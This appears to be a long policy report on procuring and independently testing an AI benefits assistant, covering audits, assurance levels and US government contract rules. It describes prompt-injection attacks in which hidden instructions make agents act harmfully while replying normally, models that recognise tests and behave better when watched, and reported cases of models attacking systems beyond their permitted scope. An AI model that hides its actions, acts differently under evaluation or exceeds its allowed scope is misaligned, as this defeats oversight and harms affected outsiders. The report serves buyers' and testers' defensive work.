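The difference is that an AI supplier can change the product overnight without the buyer noticing. The city could ask the integrator to record the exact model version and instructions that testers examined, give notice before changing either, and keep the old version available until the new one passes testing. New filters and sources of information should also count as changes, because both can alter the system's answers.

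A full retest after every change would be too expensive, but the city can reuse the hundred real questions from the trial. If 2% of answers are normally wrong and the city rejects any update that produces six or more errors, it would catch an update that raised the error rate to 10% about 94% of the time. It would reject an update that left the rate at 2% less than 2% of the time. The same questions would be nearly useless for detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, so rare but serious failures still need larger tests.

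### Risks that come from tools and use

Whether a wrong answer does harm depends on what the assistant can do and what people use it for. People could use the same language model to suggest recipes or to decide whether a family keeps its housing benefit.

In the 2025 contest, participants could attack an agent directly in conversation or hide instructions in something it would read, such as a web page or a file. Zou and colleagues report success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for hidden instructions. For attacks aimed at a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Because participants chose their own targets and methods, the difference does not cleanly measure how much more dangerous hidden instructions are. But it is large enough that a buyer should not rely on a test of conversation alone when the product also reads documents.

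The damage may be hard to see. In the later contest, most successful attacks had to make the agent do something harmful and then give the user a normal-looking reply. In one scenario, an email assistant marked an urgent message about a contract as read and left it out of its summary. Dziemian and colleagues told participants more about each agent than a real attacker usually knows, so their attack success rates may be too high for everyday conditions. They also allowed only one exchange, which ruled out attacks that build up over a conversation.

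Suppose the city's assistant only answers questions at first. A year later, the integrator lets residents upload payslips and has the assistant fill in their applications. The model may be unchanged, but outsiders can now feed it text through uploaded files, and its mistakes can end up in an application. The contract should list the tools and data the assistant may use and require a new test before the integrator adds to the list. The city should also keep to the safeguards it promised. If it tells the integrator that staff will check every application and then drops the check, the test results will no longer apply to how the city uses the product.

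Testers can also attack complete products, rather than models placed in a simulated setting. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), several developers are sponsoring a three-week public bounty for hidden-instruction attacks on the versions of agents that customers use. Buyers should learn more from its results than from a contest on the bare models, but still nothing about an integrator's payslip reader.

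### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a web server undergoing a penetration test, an AI model might behave better if it can recognise that it is being tested. Newer models are better at recognising tests than older ones.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and the rest from ordinary use, and asked whether each came from a test. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect recognition. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

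The models answered a direct question, so the scores measure what they can recognise when prompted, not how often it comes up in their reasoning or whether they act on it. The records of ordinary use came from public collections, which may differ from what a developer's customers type.

There is less evidence about how suspecting a test affects a model's behaviour. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that 24 of 37 open-weight models recognised tests better than chance. Firm refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when the researchers presented a request as hypothetical. Such framing made a statistically significant difference in 21 of 140 comparisons, compared with about seven expected by chance at the usual threshold. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) adds that different kinds of suspicion affect behaviour differently, so a single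 figure for how often a model suspects a test can mislead.

A test may therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave well because it suspects it is being watched, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside the permitted scope. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples from Astra when the model reasoned at length. In an earlier review of more than 2,700 records from its own tests, AISI found only a few cases in which a model noticed the test and acted differently. The two reviews used different methods, so their results can't be compared to measure how fast the problem is growing.

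Suppose a model fails 5% of the time in ordinary use but only 1% of the time when it detects a test. If it detects 40% of the tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 3.4%. If it detects 90% of them, they will measure 1.4%, and the city will expect less than a third of the failures it gets. More testing of the same kind would make the 1.4% figure more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 5%.

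The contract could ask testers to report how often the model showed signs of recognising a test, and whether it behaved differently when it did. City staff can also pose as residents on the live website, with invented households and the spelling mistakes real people make. This is a simple check that would be hard to arrange for biological weapons. If the assistant does much worse with the staff than it did in the formal test, the city should trust the live result. The integrator must agree to this in advance, because the service may forbid made-up identities.

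### Which results carry over to the city's assistant

The developer's report on its model can still save the integrator some work. How much depends on the finding.

| Finding about the model | How far it carries over | What the city still needs |
|---|---|---|
| It resists requests for help with weapons or hacking | Largely, if the version and filters are the same | Written confirmation of both from the integrator |
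| It sometimes obeys instructions hidden in a document | As a warning; the rate will depend on the assistant's tools | A test with the kinds of document residents upload |
| It treats English and Spanish speakers alike on general questions | Weakly | Matched questions about the city's own benefits |
| It did something dangerous with its safeguards off | As evidence of what it can do | The result with safeguards on |
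| It scores well on a test of general knowledge | Hardly at all | A test on current benefit rules |

A bad test result for the model is more likely to apply to the assistant than a good one. If the model follows hidden instructions, the assistant probably will too unless the integrator has added a safeguard, and the city can ask for evidence that the safeguard works. If the model passes, the integrator's instructions, tools or data may still introduce a failure.

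Comparisons between models also help the integrator choose which one to build on. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, draws this lesson from the sharp differences between models in the later contest. It adds that attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones, but not the reverse. An integrator that switches to a cheaper, weaker model should therefore assume that attacks known to work on the old one will also work on the new one.

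The integrator's additions may matter more to the city than the model does. If the model's own mistakes make 0.1% of answers wrong and an outdated benefit rule makes another 2% wrong, a report that identified every model mistake would cover less than a twentieth of the wrong answers.

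## Who tests, who pays and who sees the report

An outside firm's test of the benefits assistant may give the city little reason to trust the assistant if the developer chose and paid the firm, limited it to the public interface, and kept the right to approve anything it publishes. The city therefore needs to ask how independent the tester was, what it could examine, and how much of its findings the city will be allowed to read.

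Few testers combine independence, good access and full publication. A bounty hunter may be independent of the developer but see only what a customer sees. A hired auditor may read internal records but hope for more work from the same client. A government institute may have both independence and good access but publish only a short summary.

### Who chooses and pays the tester

Philanthropists and AI developers fund most of the organisations that assess advanced AI. Brundage and colleagues argue that a tester's fee should never depend on its findings, but they think this rule is not enough by itself. A tester that wants to be hired again or get early access to the next model still has a reason to be lenient with the developer. Access may matter more than money, since a group funded entirely by donations can do little if developers stop giving it access.

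Accounting has had the same problem for longer. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen was partly checking work it had helped design. Rules elsewhere often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven clients to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. A firm that works only on the most advanced models may not find that many clients, and Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher threshold.

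They list several other ways to pay for audits, all of which have drawbacks.

| Who pays | Why the tester might be stricter | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer | It loses money if it underestimates the risk | It has nothing at stake in harms its policy excludes |
| A regulator, from a common fund | The developer cannot reward leniency with more work | Officials must be able to tell good testers from bad |
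| Business customers | They bear the cost of a misleading report | Each customer may wait for another to pay |
| The industry, through a levy | No single developer controls the money | An industry body may protect its members |

Brundage and colleagues favour none of these because there is little evidence of how well each works, but they think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention. In January 2026 they called for progress on alternatives by the end of the year.

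A buyer can reduce the problem without changing who pays. The city could pick the tester from three that the integrator proposes, and require the integrator to report if it dismisses or replaces the tester. That would make tester shopping harder to hide. The city should also ask about financial ties unrelated to the test, because many AI experts own shares in the companies they might examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the audited company but let other team members hold shares if they disclose them. A stricter rule might leave too few qualified people.

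### What the tester can examine

A tester's access limits what it can find, however independent it is.

| What the tester gets | What it can find out | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public use: sending inputs and reading outputs (black-box access) | How often chosen attacks or questions cause a failure | Failures it never thinks to provoke |
| Deeper interfaces: the model's written reasoning, the probabilities behind its answers (grey-box access) | Signs that the model recognised a test or nearly failed | Abilities that leave no trace in what the tester sees |
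| Model internals: the weights and the calculations inside the model (white-box access) | Weak points that trial and error would probably not reach | How the company uses the model in practice |
| Staff and records: training data, logs, incident reports, interviews (outside-the-box access) | Whether the company did the tests it claims to have done | Anything the company leaves out of its records |

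*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving testers more access. A tester who can only send questions has to guess which ones will produce harmful answers. With access to the model's internals, the tester can calculate which changes to a question push the model towards a harmful answer, and can train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability is gone or only suppressed. The developer's records help explain why a failure happened, which makes it easier to fix.

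Developers worry that testers will leak or steal a model worth billions of dollars. Casper and colleagues answer that testers could work through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises, under legal duties of confidentiality. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AISI have also tried a technical method that hides the model from the tester and the test from the developer, but only on small systems that were not in production.

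In practice, most testers get much less than this. Brundage and colleagues report that testers rarely see a model more than a few weeks before release and sometimes have only days. Developers may limit how many questions a tester can send, or update the model during testing, which invalidates the earlier results. They also often decline to promise that they won't train on the test questions. If they do train on them, the model may do well on the next test because it has already seen the questions.

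Special access can also distort a result. An attacker might split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. A tester with a privileged account can't tell whether the developer would notice, because the developer would treat that account differently. Someone has to test this with ordinary accounts, without warning the people who monitor them.

The city can insist on access to the integrator's side of the product, including the model's instructions, the filters, the record of changes and user complaints, though it cannot get a tester into the developer's offices. This access would not expose the developer's model, and it covers the part of the product most likely to contain an outdated benefit rule.

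### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and independence in a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level means that readers can be more confident in the auditor's conclusion, not that the company is safer. An audit at a high level could conclude that a company's safeguards are poor. Buyers could easily misread the scale, as they misread the assurance levels in Common Criteria.

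| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors can detect | What they cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed systems; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Careless safety work; cherry-picked results; a tested model that differs from the one in use | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training of new models; sophisticated fraud |
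| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

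At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for how it works and test one system themselves. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff in several departments and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, they can look into any part of the company they choose, and someone other than the company must pay them. AAL-4 would involve several separate teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the computer hardware, and is meant to convince even a rival government.

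Audits at the lower levels can lead to what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which auditors draw wrong conclusions about a company from accurate findings about what they examined. For example, a developer might run a well-protected flagship model alongside a cheaper one with weaker filters. If the city's integrator rents the cheaper model, an AAL-1 audit of the flagship would be accurate but of little use to the city.

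Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did one of the first AAL-1 audits when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year if companies invested in it. They described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 possible in late 2027.

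AAL-3 and AAL-4 are hard to reach partly because auditors would have to show that nobody had left out anything important. An employee can switch off a safeguard in moments or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. To rule out a secret model, auditors would need to account for how the company used its computing power, and the techniques for this are immature. Rewards for whistleblowers might help, but auditors could never be sure that everyone who knew something had come forward.

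Secrecy also gets in the way, because the evidence that would convince a sceptic is often the information most worth stealing. Cryptography can let a company prove a fact about its model without revealing anything else, but these proofs still take too much computation for practical use at scale. The company could also change its systems the day after an audit, so it would have to be monitored continuously. US regulators deal with this at the largest banks and at nuclear plants by stationing inspectors on site, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors could do the same.

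A tender that required AAL-3 today would probably attract either no bids or dishonest ones. Even an AAL-1 audit would cost far more than one city could spend on checking a website assistant. But if the 150 cities from the earlier example split the cost of a $450,000 audit of the developer's model, each would pay $3,000, and together they could choose the auditor.

### Who decides what buyers can read

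Developers usually hire outside testers under confidential contracts and can strongly influence when the testers work, what they test and what they publish. Sometimes the public doesn't learn who the testers were. According to Brundage and colleagues, Google DeepMind frequently mentions third-party assessment without naming the assessors, so buyers can't easily find out what the assessors were allowed to do or say.

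Some secrecy is reasonable. Explaining in full how testers got past a filter on biological weapons would help others do the same, and test questions lose much of their value once a developer can train on them. Brundage and colleagues accept these reasons but think developers withhold much more than the reasons justify. They propose that the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators get the full report. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. Outsiders such as customers would get a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. METR has already done something similar by reading an unredacted safety document and commenting publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

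Even a fair summary can leave out flaws the buyer most wants to know about, because auditors often let a company repair problems before they publish. These repairs make the product safer, but a company that had twenty serious flaws may get as clean a report as one that had none. The city should therefore ask about repaired flaws as well as remaining ones.

The city may get the full report if it signs a confidentiality agreement. Its staff could then check which version the testers examined and which weaknesses remain. But they might not be able to show the report to an outside expert or warn another city about it. Comparing Delve's leaked SOC 2 reports exposed the repetition in them, but customers who each hold one confidential report couldn't make such a comparison. The vendor may also hesitate to share documents that the city might later have to release under public-records law.

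The contract can reduce these drawbacks. The city could ask for permission to share the report with its advisers and other public bodies considering the same product. It could also ask to see the test plan before testing begins. Brundage and colleagues recommend that testers write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they know the results. If the city has a copy of the plan, it will notice when the final report omits a planned test.

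### Protection for outsiders who find flaws

Many useful testers have no contract with the developer. They may be academics, journalists or charities that help people claim benefits. Developers' terms of use often forbid the kinds of requests testers have to try, so they risk losing their accounts or being sued.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith research or suspend researchers' accounts for it. Independent bodies such as universities could vet the researchers, so that developers couldn't reserve the protection for people they liked.

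Developers have reasons to limit such promises. A request for help with a weapon looks much the same whether it comes from a researcher or a criminal, and a criminal who is caught could claim to be doing research. Even an honest tester might obtain dangerous instructions or another user's data and fail to keep them secure. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only testers who can show that they followed published rules. They also want to avoid a situation in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. Developers could make most of these commitments without waiting for a law.

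Protected testers also need somebody to report to. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop at which Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, compared AI with penetration testing, where researchers know whom to tell about a flaw and when. A flaw in a rented model affects its developer and every company that builds on it, and Carlini said it was unclear which of them a researcher should contact. Bias and harmful answers are the failures that matter most to the city's residents, and Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said existing legal protections were written for security testing and should explicitly cover research on both.

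*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for a standard form for reporting AI flaws, broad-scope disclosure programmes, and a shared centre that passes each report to everyone affected. Such a centre could tell the city's integrator about a flaw found in another company's product built on the same model. Until one exists, the city can require the integrator to publish a contact address, forward relevant reports to the developer and promise not to sue people who report problems in good faith.

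### How a buyer can judge the tester

At the same workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said that the field lacked clear frameworks for deciding which evaluators to trust and on which subjects, according to Stanford HAI. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common web security flaws, has since published some guidance for buyers, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* (2026). It separates simple chatbots from agents that use tools, and warns about providers that rely on stock collections of jailbreaks or report vague scores. The city could ask each bidder for a sample report and a few attacks written for a benefits assistant.

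California has gone further and will regulate AI auditors directly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the subject in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. The state must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must give the audited company a report with a signed statement that they followed the law, and they may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

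Buyers will learn more from registration about an auditor's conduct than about its skill, because most of the requirements in the digest concern disclosure and independence. The employment rule also became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from joining the audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to its digest, the final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the audited company only while they are taking part in the audit.

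SB 813 deals more directly with skill. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must act by 1 January 2028 on the selection and regulation of "independent verification organisations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. A press release from the California State Senate says the framework is voluntary and that these organisations must use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. Under an early version, if somebody sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. The final digest contains no such presumption, so developers have less reason to look for a certificate that is easy to get.

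Neither law will help a city buying an assistant in 2026, so the city still has to ask who will test it, what similar systems they have tested, how much of their income comes from the vendor and what they are forbidden to publish. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, but the city doesn't need these specialists to find wrong advice about housing benefit. An experienced benefits officer would probably do that better.

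### When the test itself causes harm

Even a competent, independent tester can do damage. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic temporarily halted external cyber evaluations (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

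An accident rate can't be estimated from three organisations without knowing how many tests took place. But the cases show that a mistake in setting up a test can harm people who never agreed to take part, and that the public may not hear of it for months. During the halt, outside testers also could not produce new evidence about the models' hacking abilities.

Penetration testers already agree on which systems they may attack. A human tester who strays into a stranger's network will usually realise it and stop, but an AI model may mistake the network for part of the exercise and carry on. A cyber test of an AI model therefore needs technical barriers as well as written rules. Somebody who did not build the test environment should check that the model cannot reach anything outside it, and a named person with the power to stop the test should watch it. The contract should also specify who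 informs an affected outsider, how quickly, and who pays for the damage.

The city's risks are smaller, but they grow as the assistant can do more. While the assistant only answers questions, staff can safely test it by posing as residents. Once it can submit applications, testers should use a copy of the benefits system filled with invented households, so that a successful attack doesn't stop a real family's payments.

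## What government buyers require

A city writing its first tender for an AI product will probably borrow wording from a larger government. US federal agencies have bought AI under several sets of rules since 2024, and most of those rules mention testing, but testing clauses differ in what they require. One might require the vendor to pay outsiders to attack its product, while another might require it only to share existing test results. A vendor that has never hired an outside tester can meet the second requirement without doing anything new.

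### Red-teaming results in the 2024 memo

The memo *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), usually known as M-24-18, set out federal rules that covered red-teaming in some detail. Young directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets purchasing policy for federal agencies.

Under Section 4(f)(v) of the memo, agencies buying generative AI for general use had to require vendors, by contract, to document their tests before and after release, their red-teaming results, and the steps they had taken to fix any problems. The results had to include those of "any relevant testing or red-teaming by third-parties". Vendors were therefore supposed to hand over any outside reports they had, even damaging ones, but had no duty to commission them.

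The documents had to explain the basis for the vendor's conclusions, in enough detail for the agency to repeat the tests where practicable. An unexplained accuracy figure, like the one a vendor offered on the AI FactSheet, would not have been enough. Young also told agencies to decide which risks the documents should cover. She suggested nine, including false answers, breaches of privacy and information about chemical or biological weapons. An agency that required the documents to cover false answers might have made a vendor run a test it had never run before, though the vendor's own staff could have run it.

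Section 4(f)(v) applied to broadly useful models that more than one part of an agency would share. Young expressly excluded products for one narrow purpose, so the section would not have helped a federal agency that wanted something like the city's benefits assistant. If the assistant affected who received benefits, it would probably have fallen under separate terms for AI that affects people's rights. Those terms gave the agency enough access and time to test the product in realistic conditions, or to have outsiders test it. But the agency could instead accept regular results from the vendor.

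Young's rules on face recognition came closest to requiring an outside test. Agencies were to seek contract terms requiring vendors to submit their systems to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where practicable. NIST already ran standing tests of face recognition, so agencies didn't need a new test for each purchase. Those tests mainly measure how accurately a system matches faces, rather than search for new ways to make it fail. For language models, agencies could count documents from the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, towards compliance, but had to ask vendors for more where appropriate.

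Requiring vendors to hand over test results without requiring them to test can discourage testing. Suppose a vendor in the invented market for AI assistants has built its product but doesn't know whether it is sound. Buyers would pay $70,000 for it untested. The product has a 52.5% chance of passing the deep test, which would raise the price to about $94,000. A failure would lower the price to about $43,000. The average is still about $70,000, so a vendor that must disclose the result gains nothing from the test and has to pay for it. If the vendor could hide a failure and still sell for $70,000, the test would be worth about $13,000 to it.

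An agency can restore the incentive by marking down bids that come without an outside test. The vendor then loses something by not looking.

The bounty platform HackerOne lobbied for the 2024 requirement. It had a clear commercial interest, but because it runs tests, it may also know what a useful report contains. The final text did not require any vendor to hire HackerOne.

Very few contracts can have included the requirement before OMB rescinded the memo on 3 April 2025. Some of Young's rules for AI that affects rights or safety applied from 1 December 2024, but the memo covered most purchases only if the agency issued the solicitation at least 180 days after the memo's issue. Counting from the memo's date, 24 September 2024, that period ended on 23 March 2025, 11 days before the rescission. Counting from its public release on 3 October, the period ended only 2 days before. Agencies could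 have used the wording early, but the rule did not last long enough for anyone to learn whether it made vendors test more.

### Tests that agencies run themselves

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-22, replaced Young's rules after Russell Vought took over OMB under President Trump. It applies to solicitations issued from 30 September 2025, so for almost six months neither memo's contract terms covered most new solicitations. The word "red-teaming" now appears only in a footnote, in an example of work the memo does not cover.

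Vought put more weight on the agency's own tests. Before choosing a product, an agency must test what vendors propose "to the greatest extent practicable". Afterwards, vendors must give the agency enough access and time to evaluate the product independently. The agency must use its own test data, which should resemble what the system will handle in use and be inaccessible to the vendor.

This is good advice for the city, which already has a hundred real questions from the benefits office and could hold some back so that no bidder can tune its assistant to the test. An agency's own staff also don't depend on the vendor for their next job. But they may not be skilled attackers, and the memo doesn't require an agency to hire any. The federal government doesn't object to paid outside testing in general, since it requires cloud providers to pay for a yearly penetration test under FedRAMP.

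M-25-22 also lets an agency save work by leaving the testing to the vendor, provided that the agency watches closely and gets results detailed enough for someone to verify or reproduce, if practicable. An agency that does this and never repeats the tests is close to accepting a self-attestation from the vendor.

The two memos differ on how freely agencies can share test results, which matters to other buyers. Under Young's terms for AI that affects rights or safety, a contract could not stop an agency from disclosing how it tested a product or what it found. Vought's terms only forbid contracts that stop agencies from "internally disclosing" the vendor's testing methods or results, so a vendor could apparently ask for a contract that prevents the agency from warning a state or city about a bad result. Vought also ordered a shared collection of tools and sample contract language, but only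 executive-branch agencies can use it.

In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy through, opened a website called USAi that helps agencies compare AI models. Agencies could try models from OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft before buying, according to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025). David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, said that each agency gets a separate copy of the site and that GSA cannot see what other agencies' users do with it.

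That separation protects an agency's work from outsiders but makes results harder to pool. If ten agencies each notice the same rare failure once, all ten may dismiss it as a fluke. The site also compares models, so an agency would learn little from it about an integrator's instructions, tools or outdated benefit rules.

### The GSA clause

OMB's next memo, M-26-04, came in December 2025 and concerns what the administration calls "unbiased AI principles". Agencies must ask sellers of language models for documentation about whether their products are truthful and ideologically neutral, but the memo does not require anyone to red-team the models. Vendors can meet part of the request with documents they already publish, such as a system card and a usage policy.

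GSA then wrote a standard clause for its own contracts. It published drafts in March and June 2026, issued the final clause on 28 September, and put it into force on 19 October. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The clause would cover a benefits assistant that a federal agency bought through GSA.

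The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required contractors to provide "existing commercial documentation" on request, including system cards, known biases and limitations, and the methods they used to test for bias. Because the documentation had to be "existing", that part of the draft did not require new outside tests. The government also had to keep confidential documents secret unless the law required otherwise.

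The final clause still requires contractors to provide documents and testing methods connected with "unbiased AI principles" if the government asks, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*. MeriTalk lists other duties, including a means of human oversight, a summary of the steps the system records as it works, and a report within 72 hours of a security incident that may affect government data. None of these duties requires the contractor to bring in an outside tester.

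However, the government reserves the right to run its own "automated assessments" for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, according to a passage quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It may also suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the problem. Vendors therefore have good reason to care about the results, even though the clause sets no pass mark.

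Other buyers could copy two details from the March draft. The government would test the system "as deployed and configured" for its users, so the results would cover the integrator's additions as well as the developer's model. The draft also counted the government's test questions as government data, which contractors could not use for training. Developers often refuse to promise outside testers that they won't train on test questions, but a buyer can get that promise by giving its questions the same protection as its residents' records.

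Automated assessments are still limited because they use a fixed set of questions, which finds only the failures its writers foresaw. A skilled red-teamer can change approach after each failed attack. Vendors may also not know what the government counts as a failure, which would make it hard to prepare for a test or dispute the result. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told FedScoop that she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content", one of the listed targets, meant.

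The clause requires contractors to tell agencies within seven days about a material change that weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful. An assistant with 2,000 conversations a day would have 14,000 in that time. The March draft would have helped agencies more with such changes, because it required contractors to make a reasonable effort to offer the old and new versions side by side for 30 days before a major replacement. With both versions, the city could rerun its hundred questions in an afternoon.

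GSA holds the company that signs the contract responsible even when another company controls the model. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that an integrator may depend on the developer to learn of model changes and security incidents. Trade groups had objected to this in comments on the June draft. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that most contractors are integrators who cannot answer for the underlying model. BSA's *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) likewise said that most of the duties concern measures only the developer controls.

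They have a point, but somebody has to answer to the buyer, and only the integrator is in a position to demand anything from the developer. As a compromise, GSA lets contractors use certificates, existing audit material and subcontractors' own attestations to show that they have checked their subcontractors. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) also describes this arrangement. The agency may therefore be relying on an integrator's assurance that is based on what the developer says about itself.

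Contractors must pass the clause's duties on to a subcontractor only if it handles government data. If an integrator runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the model's developer handles no government data and so has no duties under the clause.

| Federal text | Applies to most new purchases | What the agency gets | What the vendor need not arrange |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-18 | From 23 March 2025, until OMB rescinded it on 3 April | Existing red-teaming results, including outsiders', and a record of repairs | An outside test, if it has never had one |
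| M-25-22 | From 30 September 2025 | Access and time for its own tests, or detailed results from the vendor | Testing by specialist attackers |
| M-26-04 | Issued in December 2025 | Documents about truthfulness and ideological neutrality | A search for security flaws |
| GSA clause | From 19 October 2026 | Documents on request, automated assessments, and notice of weaker safeguards | Attacks by people who adapt as they go |

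GSA's clause governs GSA's own contracts. The Defense Department issued separate contract templates in October 2026, so a vendor that sells to both may face two sets of terms.

### A test with a classified benchmark

Under Executive Order 14409, the government also tests models that developers volunteer. The benchmark it uses is classified, so an ordinary buyer can't read the questions or judge how hard they are, but the secrecy also makes it hard for developers to train on them.

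Buyers who cannot see the results can learn very little from the tests. Knowing that a model took part is informative only if developers of weak models usually stay away, and they have little reason to stay away if they expect the results to remain secret. If a developer announces that its model took part, a hurried purchasing officer could easily read this as a pass.

The city could ask the integrator to find out which version of the model the government tested, when, whether its safeguards were on, and whether the developer changed anything as a result. The developer might be able to answer without revealing the test questions, although secrecy rules could prevent even that. A classified benchmark is also unlikely to cover housing benefit, so the city would do better to write its own questions and keep them secret, as the government does.

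### When the buyer wants fewer refusals

A large customer can also press a developer to remove safeguards. Under GSA's March draft, an AI system could not have refused a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", and the government would have had a licence to use it for any lawful purpose. Contractors would not have had to retrain the model, so the rule would mainly have affected the filters and usage rules around the model. Red-teaming results for the commercial product would therefore have been a poor guide to the version the government used.

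Agencies had understandable reasons to want this. A public health laboratory may need answers about dangerous viruses that a developer rightly withholds from the public, and child abuse investigators have to analyse material that most filters would block. Agencies also answer to courts and elected officials, while a vendor can change its policies at any time.

A model may not be able to do a lawful task safely. For example, the law might allow an agency to let an assistant reject benefit claims on its own, even if the developer knew that it made too many mistakes. A usage policy is one of the few ways a developer can act on that knowledge after selling access. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* reports that GSA dropped the licence for "any lawful Government purpose" from the June draft.

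The Defense Department had already fought over the same question with Anthropic. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes an ultimatum in which the department reportedly told the company to allow use of its model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to keep limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

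The department argued that the law already governs such uses and that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons alone, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered records into a detailed picture of someone's life. Both sides can be partly right, since an army can't easily rely on a supplier that may refuse mid-operation, and the supplier may know better than the army how often its model makes mistakes.

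When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts in March 2026. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures after finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related supply-chain designation while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary and did not settle whether a vendor may limit what the government does with a model.

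The last step in the argument for buyer requirements is that developers change their conduct to win sales. The dispute is a warning that the prospect of sales gives developers a reason to satisfy the buyer whether or not the buyer wants a safer product. In the earlier repair example, the developer had a total margin of $50 million. If a government that provided 20% of that margin threatened to leave unless the developer removed a filter, keeping the filter would cost the developer $10 million. The developer would keep it only if the filter was worth at least that much in other customers' trust, avoided accidents or its own principles.

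### Model clauses in Europe and a review duty in Canada

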